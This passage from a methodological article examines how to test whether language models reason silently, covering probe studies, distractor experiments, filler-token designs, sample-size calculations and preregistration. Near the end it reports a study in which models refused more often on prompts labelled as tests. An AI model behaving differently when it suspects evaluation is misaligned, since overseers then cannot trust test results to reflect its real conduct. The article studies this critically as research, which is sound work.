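and asked for A. He compared Qwen2.5-72B, told to answer directly, with a Mistral model of seven billion parameters that other researchers had trained to work without written steps. At each layer, he trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict each variable's value. He kept all the values between 0 and 19, and used 1,600 problems for training and 400 for testing.

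In the trained Mistral, each value became readable in later layers than the one before. On five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before reaching the end. In Qwen, the probes found the first value and the final answer but hardly any of the values between, even though Qwen solved 65.2% of the five-step problems. Yu suggests that Qwen may be guessing from experience rather than working through the problem.

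Guessing is unlikely to explain 65% accuracy when there are 20 possible answers, but at least two other explanations fit the probe results. First, Qwen could add up the changes without following the chain. In the example, −5 + 2 + 5 − 1 is +1, so A is 8 + 1 = 9. Qwen would still be calculating the answer, but without computing D, C or B at the end of the prompt.

Second, the model may work out each value while reading its line. D is determined at the end of the second line, and its value could stay there, where a probe on the last token of the prompt wouldn't find it. This fits Yu's own test of the problem's layout, in which he reversed the order of the lines, so that A = B − 1 came first and E = 8 last, or divided all the numbers by ten.

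| Model | Steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |
| Trained Mistral | 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Trained Mistral | 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 15.2% |
| Trained Mistral | 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% |

In the reversed order, the model can't compute anything until it reaches the last line, so it can't solve the chain as it reads. Qwen's accuracy on five steps fell by 50 points. A model that adds up the changes should lose less accuracy, because the changes are the same in either order. Yu interprets the drop as a sign that answers without written reasoning are unreliable, which is right in practice. The drop is weaker evidence about whether the model takes steps, since the Mistral model, which did take them, also lost most of its accuracy.

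*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) identifies a more specific failure, mainly in GPT-2 models trained on multi-step arithmetic. These models learned to chain the numbers in a problem without tracking what each variable stands for. With a = 5, b = a + 3 and c = b − 2, a running total gives the right answer, 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. If the last line is c = 20 − b, subtracting 20 from the running total of 8 gives −12, but the right answer is 20 − 8 = 12. The shortcut fails whenever a variable is the quantity being subtracted. The paper reports the same weakness in leading language models of the time.

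In DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues could read the intermediate values for systems of equations in order of depth even without filler, so at least one general model goes through steps that it wasn't specially trained to take silently. They also cite a 2024 study of questions that chain two facts, in which Biran and colleagues located the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. Feeding a late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of wrong answers. As with the trained Mistral, the model seems to have failed because it ran out of layers, not because it skipped the reasoning.

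But these results don't rule out the running total. In the systems of equations, each line multiplies a variable by 2 or 3 and then adds or subtracts a constant, so no variable is subtracted. A running total therefore produces the same values as proper substitution (50, 100, 79, 158, 129), and the lens would show them either way. Even with a running total, the model has to pick out the relevant lines by name. Adding a line such as cad = 150 − 2 × bec would distinguish the two methods. If bec is 50, substitution gives 50 and the running total gives −50.

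A running total is still an intermediate result that affects the answer, so it counts as implicit reasoning as defined here. The shortcut limits which problems the model can solve, but the model isn't guessing when it gets an answer right.

### A single score for hidden reasoning

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* proposes a Hidden CoT Detection Score, a single number meant to indicate whether a model is reasoning without showing it. The score is convenient for comparing many models, but it can't by itself distinguish a value that is merely present inside the model from one that the answer depends on.

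The small reasoning model in that paper kept writing out its reasoning even when told not to, so a high score for such a model could reflect written reasoning rather than hidden reasoning. Comparisons with other models would mean little unless the replies contained only the answer.

Any such score also needs testing on cases where we already know whether the filler tokens hold reasoning about the question. One such case is filler masked so that it can't draw on the question, which means it holds no reasoning about it even when accuracy goes up. If the score rises with accuracy here, it is responding to the general effect of the extra tokens.

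## When irrelevant content makes answers worse, does that show a lack of reasoning?

A distractor can lower a model's score for reasons other than the one critics often infer, that the model only matches patterns. For example, the added sentence may be relevant to the question. In most of the main distractor studies, the model writes out its reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about what it computes silently.

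### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) report the best-known distractor experiment in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For a variant called GSM-NoOp, they also added statements that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

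All 25 models did worse with such statements. These are the scores of six of them, all from 2024:

| Model | Without the statement | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | −15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | −28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | −31.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | −56.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | −58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | −62.7 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, probably because similar statements called for those operations in the training data. For example, models often treated any mention of a discount as a cue to multiply.

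The paper's best evidence for this is a follow-up test whose prompt contained eight solved GSM-NoOp questions, each with a solution that ignored the extra statement. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. If these models had only been unsure whether to use the statement, the examples should have helped. In another test, the eight examples were versions of the same question without the statement, and performance again hardly changed. This is weaker evidence, because an extra statement might seem important after eight versions that lack it.

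They also reported lower scores when only the names and numbers changed, but this result has held up less well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison on 20 open models, allowing for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for about half of the remaining cases. This criticism doesn't apply to the table above, where both columns come from the same templates and the differences are far too large to be chance.

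The written solutions give a better idea of what went wrong. One question asks how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items first and got 7 × $9 − 8 × $3 = $39. Each step is correct, but the solution answers a question about what is left after the donation. The word "if" encourages this reading, although a careful reader would probably still say $60.

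A second error came on a question that gives today's prices for some school supplies, which add up to $291, and asks what the buyer should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Both errors lower an accuracy score equally, though only the second clearly shows a failure to understand the question.

### Which clauses are really irrelevant?

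*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the original GSM-NoOp questions were never released, Opus 4.6 wrote a new irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. Scores on these questions fell by almost exactly as much as in the original study.

GPT-5.5 then labelled each of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labelled only 117 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. The models scored zero to two points lower with those clauses than without them, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

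In one of the rejected clauses, three baskets by a basketball player called Qasim "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". Suppose the question says that he made ten three-pointers and six two-pointers and asks for his total.

- If the counts already take the review into account, the total is 10 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 42.
- If the review came after the counts, three baskets move from one group to the other, and the total is 7 × 3 + 9 × 2 = 39.

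The answer key lists 42, the answer to the question without the clause. A model that answers 39 gets no credit, even though it had to work out which baskets changed, adjust two counts and recompute the total. On this item, a model that skipped the clause would score higher despite doing less reasoning.

The post concludes that models were sensibly acting on information that might matter, since a questioner would otherwise have little reason to mention it. That is plausible for items like Qasim's, but the audit has weaknesses. On 117 questions, a score near 95% has a margin of error of about four points, so a modest real loss could have gone unnoticed. The auditors were also language models. A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, and agreement between the two audits was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The drops were indistinguishable from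 zero under either audit.

A more serious concern is that a model may label a clause ambiguous because the model itself tends to use that clause in its answer. The filter would then remove the questions that models get wrong, and the drop would disappear whether or not people found those clauses ambiguous. Some of the decisions do look inconsistent. The audit kept a clause about unpaid days off in an earlier month but rejected one about last month's sale price, though both describe the past and neither seems to affect the present.

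The two explanations also overlap. School problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model trained on them should learn to expect every number to matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues regard this as pattern matching, while the rerun's interpretation is that the model has made a reasonable inference about what the questioner wants. An expectation learned from training data can be both. A researcher could test whether a model can set it aside by stating in the prompt that some details may be irrelevant. The eight solved examples served a similar purpose in 2024 and didn't help the two small models, but newer models may respond differently.

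### Length, numbers and meaning

A distractor makes the question longer, adds a number and suggests an extra operation. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested these three changes separately. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to write three irrelevant clauses for each template, then picked one that left the answer unchanged but was plausible enough to distract. They also wrote neutral clauses of matching length, some with the distractor's numbers and some with no numbers. For comparison, they used existing questions by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which an added clause requires one more step and changes the answer.

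With written reasoning, the three models' scores changed by the following number of points:

| Added clause | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, without numbers | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Neutral, with the distractor's numbers | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Irrelevant but plausible | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |
| Relevant, requires another step | −3.8 | −9.8 | −4.0 |

Added length explains almost none of the loss in accuracy. Stray numbers explain some of it, and the rest depends on what the added clause seems to mean. The models did fairly well when they needed the extra clause to answer. Llama got 91.2% of these harder questions right, compared with 78.0% of those where it only had to ignore the clause. A model that had learned only the standard form of each question should have trouble with both kinds. The results look more like a tendency to use whatever information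 the question provides.

These losses are much larger than those in the audited rerun. The models are older than those in the rerun, except for GPT-4o, and the researchers deliberately chose tempting clauses, whereas the audit removed anything that a reasonable solver might use. Qu and Gomes checked by hand that the clauses in a random subset didn't change the answer, but a researcher who knows the intended answer will find it hard to notice a second interpretation.

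The study also covers answers without written reasoning, which are closer to implicit reasoning. In this setting, Llama solved 24.1% of the plain questions, 23.7% with a neutral clause without numbers, 17.4% with a neutral clause that had numbers, and 14.0% with a plausible distractor. So the numbers alone caused about two-thirds of the loss, compared with about a third when the model wrote out its reasoning. An unneeded number may be harder to discard when the model has to do everything in one pass, though the low starting score limits the comparison.

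Qu and Gomes then used activation patching to find where the distractor takes effect in Llama's 80 layers. Their earlier measurements suggested that the model drops the details of the story by layer 22, plans the operations by layer 36, fills in the numbers at layer 40 and computes the result in the remaining layers. They took 346 pairs in which Llama solved the neutral version but failed on the distractor version, and replaced the hidden states over the failed question with those from the solved one. Replacing them at layers up to 22 fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, the effect had fallen to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

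Recovery in the early layers is nearly automatic, as with the patches between kinds of filler, so the informative part is where it declines. The decline suggests that the distractor changes the plan of operations before the model has filled in any numbers. Some attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention in each layer) also lowered the model's score for the opening of the wrong step. Doubling the output of 134 such heads corrected 51% of the failures, while doubling the output of a similar number of randomly chosen heads corrected 19%. About 32 percentage points of the improvement therefore depend on the choice of heads, and the rest is probably regression to the mean.

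These results are evidence against the idea that the model has no intermediate steps, but they don't distinguish a reasoning error from a different reading of the question. A model that interpreted the question as excluding the small kiwis would also plan a subtraction, and the change would appear in the same layers.

### Shakespeare before a mathematics problem

Completely unrelated text largely avoids the ambiguity, because nobody would mistake a random document for a condition of a mathematics problem. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduced NoisyBench, which adds such text to 11 existing tests of reasoning, document search, tool use and social or safety-related behaviour. Each question appears in four versions: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a distractor that a language model wrote to resemble the question.

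Random documents lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 84.4% to 72.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 87.7% to 81.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The AIME drop is about two problems out of 30.

The headline result is a fall of up to 80%, which exaggerates the typical loss. It refers to an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean,

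H = 11 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₁₁),

which a single score near zero can pull down a long way. On a test of customer service for a shop, this model's score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. Without that test, the harmonic mean would have fallen by about 51%. The ordinary average over all 11 tests fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, or by 45%.

Lee and colleagues also write that merely random distractors can undo a model's safeguards, and cite Gemini's drop from 94.0% to 60.5% on the BBQ stereotype test. But their results show that this drop came from hard negatives, which are texts written to resemble the question. Random documents lowered the score only to 90.0%, and random chats to 84.0%. A hard negative can look like evidence, so a model that follows it may be trusting a bad source instead of failing to reason. Their filter removed distractors that might help the model (2.7% of the data), but a study of reasoning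 also has to remove distractors that give the model a good reason to change its answer.

Even the losses from random documents could have more than one cause. In Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev's *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models that reason in writing wrote much less when unrelated text came before the problem. In one condition, each of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems followed a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

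| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |

Among the five models, those that shortened their reasoning more also lost more accuracy. With so few models this is only suggestive, and the smaller losses could be chance. The largest cut in reasoning length was 74%, when Gemini 3 Flash answered GPQA questions after an unrelated one, yet its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Shorter reasoning can therefore be harmless, perhaps because much of what the model normally writes is repeated checking. In a separate test on 30 of the olympiad problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones.

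Rodionov and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B briefly mentioned Shakespeare, called it irrelevant and moved on. It used 12% fewer tokens than usual to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after that. It seems to have understood the problem but done less double-checking.

To test whether the surrounding text caused this directly, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens of nearly finished reasoning and had the model write them again. The reasoning before the cut was the same for every amount of unrelated text. With no unrelated text in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of the new continuations. This rose to 26% with 128 unrelated tokens and 46% with about 16,000. The word "wait", which often introduces a second check, became about half as common with the longest text.

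This is good evidence that irrelevant text makes the model stop earlier. Stopping earlier doesn't explain the whole loss, though, since Rodionov and colleagues also report that forced extra checks worked less well when the irrelevant text was present. The model may therefore reason less and also somewhat less well.

Lee and colleagues report what seems to be the opposite: when distractors are present, accuracy declines as the written reasoning gets longer. But models tend to write more on harder questions, so long solutions would often be wrong even if the extra length helped. Rodionov and colleagues avoid this confound by comparing the same problems with and without the added text.

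### Personas that help, once the model expects them

If irrelevant text always disrupted reasoning, training a model with it should not help. In *Input-Time Scaling*, Huang and Guo (2025) attached short descriptions of a person to mathematics problems, using some personas related to the problem and others deliberately unrelated. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 problems with or without personas, then tested each version both ways. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions for models trained on the less carefully selected of their two training sets.

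| Personas in training | No persona in the test | Unrelated persona in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| Unrelated | 35.0% | 63.3% |
| Related | 38.3% | 73.3% |

Huang and Guo argue that irrelevant text stops the model from learning shortcuts and pushes it toward reasoning that generalises. If so, the models trained with personas should also do well on plain problems, but in the middle column they scored about 20 points lower on those problems than the model trained without personas. They seem to rely on a persona as part of the normal format, much as the Qwen3-235B that Baherwani and colleagues trained on paired questions relied on having some text before its second answer.

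The benefit is also less certain than the dependence. The two competitions together have 60 problems, so the rise from 56.8% to 63.3% is about four problems. On the other training set, using unrelated personas in both training and testing lowered the score from 50.5% to 43.3%. The best result in the table, 73.3%, is the highest of 16 combinations, so it probably overstates the true figure.

Still, a large change in score can reflect how far a prompt departs from those the model was trained on, whether irrelevant text is added or removed. In the experiment, removing irrelevant text lowered accuracy by 28 points for the model trained on unrelated personas. It would be strange to conclude that this model can reason about a problem only when the prompt also describes an unrelated person.

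### A steady answer can also be a bad sign

Neither a drop in score nor a stable score proves whether a model reasons. A model that had memorised the answer to every GSM8K question would be unaffected by irrelevant additions such as small kiwis, Shakespeare or a persona, but it would also give the old answer after a change that required a new one. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports that models did fail to respond to changes that should have altered their answers. If someone changes "largest" to "smallest" in a programming task, a model that returns the same program has made an error.

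Researchers can separate these cases by adding an irrelevant clause to one copy of a question and a relevant clause to another:

| How the model treats an added clause | Irrelevant clause | Relevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Works out whether it matters | Right | Right |
| Ignores every addition | Right | Wrong |
| Uses every addition | Wrong | Right |

Llama 3.3 70B, with 78.0% and 91.2%, is closest to the first row but leans toward the third. The measures of sensitivity and criterion used earlier for yes-or-no questions make this more precise. Let a hit be the use of a relevant clause and a false alarm the use of an irrelevant one. If we treat every wrong answer as a mistake about the clause, Llama's hit rate is 91% and its false-alarm rate 22%, so

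d′ = 1.35 + 0.77 = 2.1 and c = −½ (1.35 − 0.77) = −0.3.

Llama distinguishes relevant from irrelevant clauses quite well, but is somewhat biased toward using any clause it is given. For Gemma 2 9B, d′ is about 0.9 and c is again −0.3. Its larger drop therefore seems to come from judging relevance less accurately, not from a stronger bias toward using extra information. These figures are rough because some errors are arithmetic mistakes, which Gemma makes more often.

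What a drop does establish is that the model's answer depends on the added text under those conditions. That matters to anyone who plans to use the model on messy documents, even if the cause turns out to be early stopping or an over-generous reading. To say more about reasoning, a study needs at least the following controls:

- **People who check relevance without seeing the answer key.** Several people should solve each question with the clause included. If four in ten subtract the small kiwis, a model that does so has made a common reading of the question, and a fair comparison is with the human rate and not with zero.
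- **Neutral text of the same length.** It should come in versions with and without the distractor's numbers, because those numbers cost Llama five points even in a harmless sentence. Random characters are a poor substitute, since gibberish can itself shift a model's choices.
- **A meaningful edit.** It should be about as long as the distractor and change the right answer, so that a model can't score well by ignoring everything new.

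The scoring also needs checking, because the rerun followed the 2024 study in taking the last number in each reply as the answer. A reply that ends "190 kiwis, including the 5 small ones" would count as 5, and a distractor makes such endings more likely. Reading a sample of the replies marked wrong would reveal such scoring errors, and would also show whether the model misread the question, stopped too early or made a mistake in the working.

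## How can a study be designed to tell the explanations apart?

Most experiments so far compare a plain prompt with a noisy one, and several explanations predict the same difference. A more informative study adds prompts for which the explanations predict different results. The example below is a study of whether counting from 1 to 100 helps a model do nested arithmetic without written reasoning. Its results are invented.

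### A prediction that the rivals deny

If the model works on the question at the filler positions, filler should help more after the question than before it. Explanations based on a cue or a longer prompt don't predict this difference.

Moving the filler would also change the gap between the question and the answer, so every prompt in the study states the question twice and ends with a copy of it:

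- No filler: question, question, answer.
- Filler first: filler, question, question, answer.
- Filler between: question, filler, question, answer.

If length, the filler's words or a gap before the answer explains the gain, accuracy should be the same for both prompts with filler. If the model computes over the filler, accuracy should be higher when the filler is between the copies.

Repeating the question, as this layout does, raises accuracy by itself in many models, which may leave less room for filler to improve it. A null result here therefore wouldn't rule out a gain from filler in the usual layout.

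Solved examples can also teach a model what to do with filler. Every prompt therefore includes the same twelve examples, four in each layout, so a difference between conditions can't come from the examples.

The study also varies whether the system prompt announces the filler. Half the prompts include a sentence like "This prompt contains a count from 1 to 100, which gives you extra space to work on the problem." Some of these prompts contain no filler, so the sentence is false. If accuracy still rises on them, the increase must come from the announcement, since these prompts contain no count.

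With three layouts and two versions of the system prompt, there are six conditions. The table shows how accuracy should change from the condition with neither filler nor announcement:

| Explanation | Announced, no filler | Filler first | Filler first, announced | Filler between | Filler between, announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation over filler | Same | Same | Same | Up | Up |
| Computation, but only when told about the filler | Same | Same | Same | Same | Up |
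| The announcement is a cue to take care | Up | Same | Up | Same | Up |
| The filler is a cue, or length helps | Same | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| A gap before the answer helps | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| General prompt sensitivity | Varies with wording | Varies with wording | Varies with wording | Varies with wording | Varies with wording |
| Chance | Small, either way | Small, either way | Small, either way | Small, either way | Small, either way |

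Output format, selection and shortcuts in the task could also produce the results in any row of the table. The researcher therefore reports the share of rejected replies in each condition and checks whether filler moves the wrong answers toward common values. The main analysis counts a rejected reply as wrong, and a second analysis uses only the questions with valid replies in all six conditions.

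A scrambled count would be a useful follow-up because it changes only the order of the tokens. When Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add a number to a recalled fact, accuracy was about ten points lower with scrambled counts and alphabets than with ordered ones. Either computation or cueing could explain this gap, since an ordered count may be easier to compute over and also easier to recognise as filler.

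### Reading the six results

Suppose the study gives these invented accuracies:

| Layout | Not announced | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 50% | 52% |
| Filler first | 51% | 53% |
| Filler between | 55% | 57% |

A study that compared only the first and last conditions would find a gain of seven points. The full table shows that one point comes from having filler, four from placing it after a copy of the question, and two from the announcement. Only the four-point gain supports the explanation that the model computes over the filler.

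A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the other. The announcement's effect is two points in every row, so its main effect is also two points. The two factors do not interact, because the effect of one does not depend on the level of the other.

Suppose the last figure were 63%. The announcement would add two points with filler first but eight with filler between, an interaction of six points. Its main effect, the average over the three rows, would be four points, which doesn't match the effect in any row. This pattern would suggest that the model makes good use of the filler mainly when told about it.

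It's safer to measure this interaction between the two layouts with filler than to compare either layout with a prompt that has no filler. The announcement is true in both layouts, but in a prompt without filler it refers to something missing, which might confuse the model. That confusion could lower accuracy and create an interaction unrelated to computation.

A regression on these data would give the same averages as the table. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026), a study of prompts for citation analysis with GPT-5, also has a design with two factors and six conditions. It notes that its model, with an intercept and five effects, is algebraically the same as estimating six separate averages. The regression is still a convenient way to get standard errors that allow for related observations.

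### How many questions the study needs

The main comparison is between filler first and filler between, without an announcement. Both prompts use the same questions, so the sample size depends on how many answers change and on how evenly the changes split, as in McNemar's test. Let ψ be the share of questions whose result changes in either direction, and δ the net gain. The number of questions needed is approximately

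n = [1.96·√ψ + 0.84·√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real. Suppose that 9% of answers go from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. Then ψ = 0.15 and δ = 0.03, so

n = [1.96 × 0.3873 + 0.84 × 0.3861]² / 0.0009 = 1.0834² / 0.0009 ≈ 1,300.

A rate of 15% is realistic. In DeepSeek V3's sums of atomic numbers, about 218 of 1,500 answers changed with counting filler, or 14.5%. The required sample is very sensitive to the size of the gain:

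| Answers that change | Net gain sought | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 points | about 470 |
| 15% | 3 points | about 1,300 |
| 15% | 2 points | about 2,900 |
| 25% | 3 points | about 2,200 |

An interaction takes more questions to detect than a single difference does. It is a difference between two differences, so its variance is about twice as large if the two are independent. Detecting an interaction of three points would take about 2,600 questions, and detecting one of 1.5 points would take about 10,400. A study with 1,300 questions could therefore miss a moderate interaction, so finding none would be weak evidence that the announcement doesn't matter.

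Asking 130 questions ten times each takes less work than writing 1,300 questions and also gives 1,300 pairs of answers, but those pairs are not all independent. The ten pairs for one question share its numbers and difficulty, so if filler happens to help on that question, it will tend to help in all ten.

Suppose the variance of a single paired result, 0.15, consists of 0.05 from real differences between questions in how much filler helps and 0.10 from redrawing the answer. With n questions and m samples of each, the standard error of the average gain is

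√[(0.05 + 0.10/m) / n].

The uncertainty is 1.1 points for 1,300 questions asked once each, and 2.1 points for 130 questions asked ten times each. Treating all the pairs in the second design as independent would understate its uncertainty by about half. Even with unlimited samples per question, the uncertainty for 130 questions would only fall to 2.0 points.

A researcher who samples eight answers per question can also choose between two scores: average accuracy and pass@8, the share of questions with at least one right answer in eight. Baherwani and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with filler raised pass@8 but had little effect on single-try accuracy. They suggest that the filler mainly made the answers more varied. A study of whether filler improves reasoning should name average accuracy as its main outcome in advance, because more varied guesses can raise pass@8 even if reasoning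 doesn't improve.

### Separating questions from wordings

A result from one wording may not hold for another, so the study runs each of the six conditions with five paraphrases of the instructions. With 1,300 questions, that makes 39,000 replies, each a single number.

*AfriSyCo* (2026), which tests whether models give in to false suggestions about African-language questions, is a good example to follow for the analysis. Its design, fixed in advance, has two factors and three prompt wordings. The analysis averages each effect first over the wordings within a question and then over the 1,415 observations, so one question in three wordings doesn't count as three questions. *AfriSyCo* also states that its margin of error doesn't cover untested wordings.

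To see how much wording matters, the researcher can split the variation in right and wrong answers. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, do this for edits that shouldn't change the answer. If p is the share of wordings under which the model gets a given question right, the total variance is

Var(p) + average of p(1 − p).

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second is large when the model answers the same question correctly under some wordings but not others.

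For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions, each asked in several wordings. It gets 40 right under every wording, 40 wrong under every wording, and each of the other 20 right under half the wordings. The average variance across wordings of the same question is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the variance between questions is 0.20. Wording therefore seems to account for 20% of the total variance of 0.25.

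But the same figures would arise if the model had a 50% chance of answering those 20 questions correctly whatever the wording. Only repeated runs of each wording can distinguish the two cases. If the model answered a question correctly in all ten runs under some wordings and in none under others, the difference would be an effect of wording. If it answered correctly in about five of ten runs under every wording, the variation would be sampling noise. Repeated runs also make it possible to separate the variance due to questions, wordings and runs.

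Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they call their estimate of the share of variance due to wording an upper bound. The share was about half in most of the open models they tested and over a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The kinds of edits they used may be a bigger reason for caution than sampling noise, since Opus ran at temperature 0. Some edits put typos in about half the words of a question, which few filler studies would count as a paraphrase. Opus lost 6.5 points on average under the most harmful word-level edit, such as typos or odd spacing, but only 0.4 under the most harmful paraphrase. GPT-5 lost 9.3 and 5.7 points, respectively.

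The precision of the filler study depends partly on how much the *gain* varies with wording. Suppose filler between beats filler first by 7, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points in the five paraphrases. The average gain is 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If other wordings vary as much, the choice of wordings alone adds a standard error of 2.5/√5, or 1.1 points, and adding questions won't reduce it. Using the variances assumed earlier, a 95% interval for the average gain across these five wordings would run from about 2.6 to 5.4 points. For other wordings of the same kind, it would run from below 1 to above 7. With 20 paraphrases, the standard error from wording would fall to about 0.6 points.

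### The same approach with degraded evidence

For blurred images, the researcher can predict the size of the shift as well as its direction. Suppose a model estimates a marker's position from a text description and a picture. The text gives a position of 0.70 and the picture gives 0.80, and the text's error has an SD of 0.05. The researcher varies only the blur and measures the picture's error at each blur level in separate trials without text.

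An observer that weights each source by its inverse variance should give the picture less weight as the picture gets worse, but the weight should not fall in a straight line. The table compares this observer with a simpler rule that lowers the picture's weight by the same amount for each step in the error.

| SD of the picture | Weight, inverse variance | Answer | Weight, straight line | Answer |
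|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.720 | 0.35 | 0.735 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.710 | 0.21 | 0.721 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.706 | 0.06 | 0.706 |

Both rules fit the sharpest and blurriest pictures equally well, so the researcher fits each rule to those two levels of blur and uses it to predict the results at the middle two. Separating the predictions with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 70 different pictures if the SD is 0.10, or about 160 if it is 0.15.

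The next step is to keep the picture sharp and make the text vaguer. If the text's SD doubles to 0.10, the weight on the picture should rise from 0.50 to 0.80, which should move the answer from 0.75 to 0.78. A model that relies more on the text whenever part of the prompt is of poor quality would move toward 0.70 instead. If the researcher varied both sources together, these opposite shifts could cancel.

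A model that weights the sources and one that switches between them can give the same average answer, so the analysis also needs the distribution of answers at each noise level. The study could tell the model that a sharp picture is blurred, to measure how far it follows the warning and how far it follows the picture.

### Writing the plan down first

A researcher can run another version of this study in an afternoon, but readers will see only the version in the paper. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much the results can depend on which version is chosen. She tested models for anchoring, in which estimates are drawn toward a number mentioned beforehand. She created 2,430 versions of the experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers.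 The results ranged from movement away from the anchor to effects well above those usual in people.

Each version covers a single question, so some of that range comes from differences between questions, which would average out in a normal study. Even so, a researcher could select models and prompts that support any of the three conclusions.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. For the filler study, the plan would specify the main comparison, the five paraphrases, the 1,300 questions, the scoring rule and how to handle rejected replies. In Vaccaro's template, researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They can run a pilot as long as they fix the rule for using its results in advance. For example, the plan could be to shorten the problems by one operation if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and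 lengthen them by one if it's above 90%.

Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can afford to keep trying versions until one works. She is replying to Horton and colleagues, whom she quotes as doubting that preregistration is of much use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Her argument is convincing, but low cost also makes it easy to run the whole study privately and register it afterwards. Requiring fresh data protects better against this. Since a program generates the arithmetic problems, the plan could commit to a random seed that nobody knows yet, such as the next week's lottery numbers.

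*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports a preregistered study with two factors and six models. The prompts came from a collection in which people had labelled each one as a test or an ordinary user's request. The models answered them with and without a note that safety researchers would review the reply. They refused 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often on prompts labelled as tests, and the difference was significant in five of the six models.

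The author controlled the note but not the label, and prompts labelled as tests also differ in length and format. The design therefore can't show which difference the models responded to, as the post acknowledges. The filler study avoids this problem by using the same questions in every condition.

The evidence is also weakly documented. The preregistration consists of dated files in the author's own code repository, where the author could change the dates. Running 200 prompts with and without the note on six models would give 2,400 replies, but the post reports 4,800. Running every prompt twice would explain the difference, but there would still be only 100 prompts of each kind. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited with a language model. The rejection is another reason to treat the figures as provisional, although it isn't evidence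 about the data itself.

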